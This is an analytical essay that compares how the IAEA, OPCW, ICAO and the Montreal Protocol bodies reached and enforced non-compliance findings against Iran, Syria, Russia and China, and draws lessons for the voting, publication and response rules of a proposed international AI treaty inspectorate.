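In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret uranium enrichment site at Natanz. Inspectors soon found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years, but the Board put off a finding of non-compliance while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. In September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of its programme, the Board made the finding by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Russia and China abstained in the first vote and supported the second.

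The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with inspectors, then imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Iran kept enriching uranium until 2015, when it accepted limits in exchange for sanctions relief. The IAEA's finding opened the way to sanctions, but imposing them also required Russia and China not to use their vetoes.

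Opinio Juris' *The Erosion of Authority* (2025) cites Libya as a success of the same process, but the dates don't support this well. Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the Board did not find it in non-compliance until the following March.

### The finding of 12 June 2025

The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). This time Russia and China voted against the finding. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. Inspectors had concluded that these sites were part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s.

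The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate and that the agency therefore could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. RUSI notes that the Secretariat, in its latest report, had seen "no credible indication" of a current secret programme of that kind. The Board also supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States, and postponed its report to the Security Council.

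Israel attacked Iran early the next morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran accused the agency of being a "partner" in the aggression (Free Malaysia Today, *Iran calls IAEA a ‘partner’ in Israel’s ‘war of aggression’*, 2025). Capocci makes a milder version of the charge in *How an Atomic Energy Agency report helped give Israel political cover*. The best evidence for this milder charge is Israel's own use of the agency's finding. Israel's foreign minister cited it alongside Israeli intelligence in a letter forwarded to the Security Council (Danon, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, 2025). Israel cited it again in a paper for the Conference on Disarmament (*Note Verbale dated 9 September 2025 from The Permanent Mission of Israel*, 2025).

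The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told CNN that military action was a political decision unrelated to the agency's reports, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. JNS's *US says IAEA censure of Iran not tied to Israeli offensive* quotes a US official saying the resolution was not "connected to Israel's actions in any way". Both had reasons to deny a link, so the timeline is better evidence. Galbraith (2025) writes in *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* that Israel had apparently prepared the attack for a long time and delayed it because of US talks with Iran. The US had started withdrawing embassy staff from Baghdad the day before the vote. President Trump pointed out that the attack came on day 61, after a 60-day deadline he had given Iran. Israel had also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without any such finding.

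The finding therefore almost certainly did not cause the attack. It may have made the attack easier to justify, and Israel evidently thought the finding worth citing. But it doesn't seem to have persuaded many governments. Galbraith records that at the Security Council's meeting after the American strikes, only Israel clearly supported the strikes, while six states besides Iran doubted that they were legal.

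A finding under the MIRI draft could do more to encourage an attack, because a party could cite it as the credible evidence that the draft requires for Protective Actions such as military strikes, even if the finding concerned only missing paperwork. Drafters could require the inspectorate to say separately whether it believes a banned training run is under way. A similar statement in Iran's case would have made it harder to present a failure to cooperate as proof of a weapons programme.

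### Iran after the strikes

Grossi withdrew his inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled that agreement in November after the Board passed another critical resolution. The bombing was probably the main reason inspectors lost access, but Iran cancelled the agreement in direct response to the resolution.

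The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a prepared response to breaches, known as snapback. Any of the main participants could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted but had no way to veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that a year later the committee overseeing the sanctions had still not met, because Russia and China deny that the sanctions are in force. Snapback gave governments that wanted to impose sanctions a legal basis for doing so, but it could not make the others cooperate.

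War broke out again on 28 February 2026. On 9 September, fifteen months after the finding, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). That is a reasonable answer for the bombed sites, but Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that Iran was also withholding access to undamaged sites, apart from the Bushehr power plant, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Russia and China voted against holding that meeting but could not stop it because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, though they could still veto any sanctions.

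In a report of 13 November, the IAEA asked Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran, Russia and China told its Board that the attacks and threats had to end before inspections could fully resume. Al-Manar, Hezbollah's television station, gives the fullest account of their statement in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*.

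Before the attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but it has been unable to verify the stock since. Strikes on a data centre could similarly destroy the chips but leave other governments unsure whether someone had moved a copy of the model. RUSI also warns that other states may conclude that openness towards inspectors helps their enemies choose targets. An AI inspectorate's chip register would include the address of every large data centre, under a treaty that also allows parties to bomb them. Drafters might persuade more states to register their chips by forbidding attacks on sites that are open to inspection.

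### Naming the attackers in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections, began investigating attacks in Syria in 2014. At first its investigators could only say whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW mechanism to identify who was responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and one attack with the nerve agent sarin. It also blamed Islamic State for two mustard agent attacks.

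The mechanism needed the Security Council's consent to continue. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack. In November Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mechanism, and it closed.

Britain and other governments then took the question to a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where no member has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24, above the required two-thirds, to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators. The new Investigation and Identification Team looks for "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court's. In April 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin twice and chlorine once in March 2017. It later blamed the air force for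 chlorine attacks on Saraqib and on Douma, where 43 people died.

Russia argued that the convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame, which it said belonged to the Security Council. It also accused the majority of amending the treaty by an ordinary vote, when a formal amendment fails if any party votes against it. Supporters of the team replied that the convention tells the Conference to oversee compliance and promote the treaty's purpose, and that its annex on alleged use already requires inspectors to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin. The reply seems stronger, because members cannot oversee a ban on using chemical weapons without asking who used them. No court has ruled on the dispute. The members settled it in November 2018 by approving the team's budget by 99 votes to 27.

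Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, members could not have created such a team over a great power's objection. An AI treaty therefore needs to specify from the start whether its inspectors may name the government behind a banned run.

Two former OPCW inspectors also disputed the organisation's earlier fact-finding report on Douma, and leaked documents lent support to the theory that someone had placed the gas cylinders there by hand. The OPCW said that the two men had not seen all the evidence. In 2023 the team published a long report examining and rejecting the theory. An AI inspectorate could face similar disputes among its own experts, and it would have trouble answering them if it published nothing, as the MIRI draft allows.

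In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote or sit on the Executive Council. Bashar al-Assad's government still admitted nothing. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, his successors promised to help the inspectors find what remained of the chemical weapons programme.

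Foreign governments used force without waiting for the findings. American missiles hit a Syrian air base three days after the sarin attack of April 2017, more than six months before the joint mechanism assigned blame. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week after the Douma attack, and the team took nearly five years to reach its finding. To persuade frightened governments to wait, the MIRI draft's procedure would have to be far quicker than the Syrian investigations.

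### Diplomats as judges

Most treaty organisations issue findings as part of supervising their members. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, can also hear cases that one member brings against another. Under Article 84 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, its Council of 36 governments decides disputes that the parties cannot settle by negotiation. The parties to a dispute may not vote on it, and a decision needs a majority of all the Council's members. Either side can appeal to the ICJ.

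On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a complaint against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in March 2022. Russia left the proceedings in June 2024, saying it did not recognise the Council's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO described this as its Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between members.

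Australia and the Netherlands had asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them (The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*). Russia instead appealed to the ICJ in September 2025 (JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision*). Under the convention, an appeal in this kind of case suspends the Council's decision, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. Russia has therefore gained a delay, as governments do when they appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has no members. But the ICJ has judges to hear the appeal, and Russia has brought a dispute about its own use of weapons before a court whose jurisdiction it seldom accepts.

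Russia called the decision politically motivated and said it relied on an inquiry led by "an interested party", the Netherlands (Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025)). The Council's members do represent governments, and they largely used evidence from outside ICAO. However, a Dutch court had examined much of that evidence before convicting three men in their absence in 2022.

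ICAO can also conduct its own investigations. After Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight in 2021, the Council sent a fact-finding team, which eventually interviewed a Minsk air traffic controller who had left the country. Because ICAO's own team gathered the evidence, it was harder to dismiss as one party's case.

In 2020 the ICJ considered whether diplomats can act as judges, in an appeal by four Arab states against Qatar. It said that standards of judicial propriety were difficult to apply to a body of government representatives, but upheld the ICAO Council's decision to hear the case. It also said that such decisions should give reasons, which the MIRI draft does not require of its own Council.

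ICAO's Council could already hear at least one kind of claim about military AI, because Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention would apply if an air-defence system fired on an airliner without a human decision. The victims' governments would not have to prove that a machine had chosen the target. China has accepted the article, but the United States has not ratified it. The accused government would probably cite the convention's provision preserving states' freedom of action in war.

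### A finding that came with money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under its compliance procedure, a government can report its own failure to comply. An Implementation Committee of ten governments studies the case and recommends a response to the Meeting of the Parties. The government concerned takes no part in drafting the recommendation. The Meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend privileges under the treaty. It can decide by a two-thirds majority but usually seeks consensus.

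In 1995 Russia warned that it could not stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the Montreal Protocol's deadline of 1 January 1996 and asked for more time. The Protocol's Implementation Committee, relying mainly on data that Russia supplied, treated the request as an admission that Russia would not comply. In December the Meeting of the Parties recorded that Russia would be in non-compliance, asked for detailed reports on its phase-out, restricted its exports of the chemicals and supported international funding. Russia objected, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway.

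The Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, gave about $60 million, and several governments contributed additional money through the World Bank to close the factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, five years late.

The management school, which holds that most breaches come from confusion or lack of means, explains this case well. But Russia also faced the export limits, and the parties could have withheld money if it had failed to follow the plan. Russia had little reason to keep the chemicals once someone would pay for replacements. A government that wants a decisive lead in AI would not give up a training run for $60 million. The approach could work better for a smaller country that had failed to report AI incidents because it had nobody to trace them. A finding could come with training, software and a date for the next review.

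The parties to the same treaty discussed China's breach but never found it in non-compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned gas, CFC-11, was falling too slowly, and air samples from South Korea and Japan later traced much of the excess to eastern China. China disputed the scale but inspected factories and punished offenders, and emissions soon fell. This shows that outside evidence can sometimes be enough to get a major power to act. But foreign scientists could measure the gas because it drifted across borders, and a secret training run would leave no such trace in the air.

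### How the MIRI Council would have voted

The table applies each organisation's voting rule to five actual votes. Under the MIRI draft's rule, the United States and China must both agree. The figures show votes for, votes against and abstentions. The OPCW's Executive Council requires a two-thirds majority of all its members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

| Decision | Vote | Majority of votes cast (IAEA) | Majority of all members (ICAO) | Two-thirds of all members (OPCW Council) | US and China both in favour |
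|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran in non-compliance, 2005 | 22–1–12 | Yes | Yes | No, 2 short | No, China abstained |
| Iran reported to Security Council, 2006 | 27–3–5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Syria given 90 days, 2020 | 29–3–9 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 1 to spare | No |
| Iran in non-compliance, 2025 | 19–3–11 | Yes | Yes, with 1 to spare | No, 5 short | No |
| Iran reported to Security Council, 2026 | 23–3–8 | Yes | Yes | No, 1 short | No |

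Only the 2006 decision had the support of both the United States and China. The 2005 finding might also have passed under a consensus rule, since an abstention does not necessarily prevent consensus. Some governments would have voted differently under another rule, because abstaining has little effect when it can't block the result. Still, the MIRI Council would probably have failed to agree on most of these cases, even though neither of its members was accused in any of them.

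Majority voting does not guarantee that members will condemn a great power. In 2011 the United States was about to miss the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline for destroying its stockpile. The OPCW's members voted 101 to 1 to let it finish late under closer reporting, without finding it in non-compliance. The United States finished in 2023. The vote was a sensible response to an openly admitted delay, but it is little guide to how members would respond to a secret breach.

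### Facts and responses that need no vote

If Washington and Beijing insisted on keeping their vetoes, the inspectorate could still publish its own report. Before the IAEA Board's vote in 2025, the agency's Secretariat described some of Iran's conduct as "contrary to its obligations" but, as RUSI notes, left the formal finding to the Board. If an AI inspectorate could publish independently, China could block a Council finding of breach against it but could not stop a chip exporter from reading that inspectors had been refused entry to a data centre. The MIRI draft instead leaves publication to the Council. Both powers would probably resist a change that exposed their own sites, though they might accept a short report without technical details.

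The draft also makes a mild response harder to arrange than a violent one, since a Protective Action can be taken without anyone's consent while a reprimand needs both powers to agree. Drafters could add intermediate steps that take effect without a vote. For example, if a state refused inspectors for seven days, chip deliveries to it could stop until the Council voted to resume them. Like snapback, this would prevent a veto from protecting the accused state, though it would still depend on suppliers obeying the rule.

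None of these changes would give an AI council the experience or access that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has. No AI body has inspectors with a right to enter data centres. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews.

Nuclear inspectors also have physical evidence that is hard to destroy. In September 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Iran had removed the contents by the time inspectors took samples the following February, but the samples still contained particles of uranium. If a government deleted an AI model and replaced the disks before inspectors arrived, the building might contain no trace of the model.
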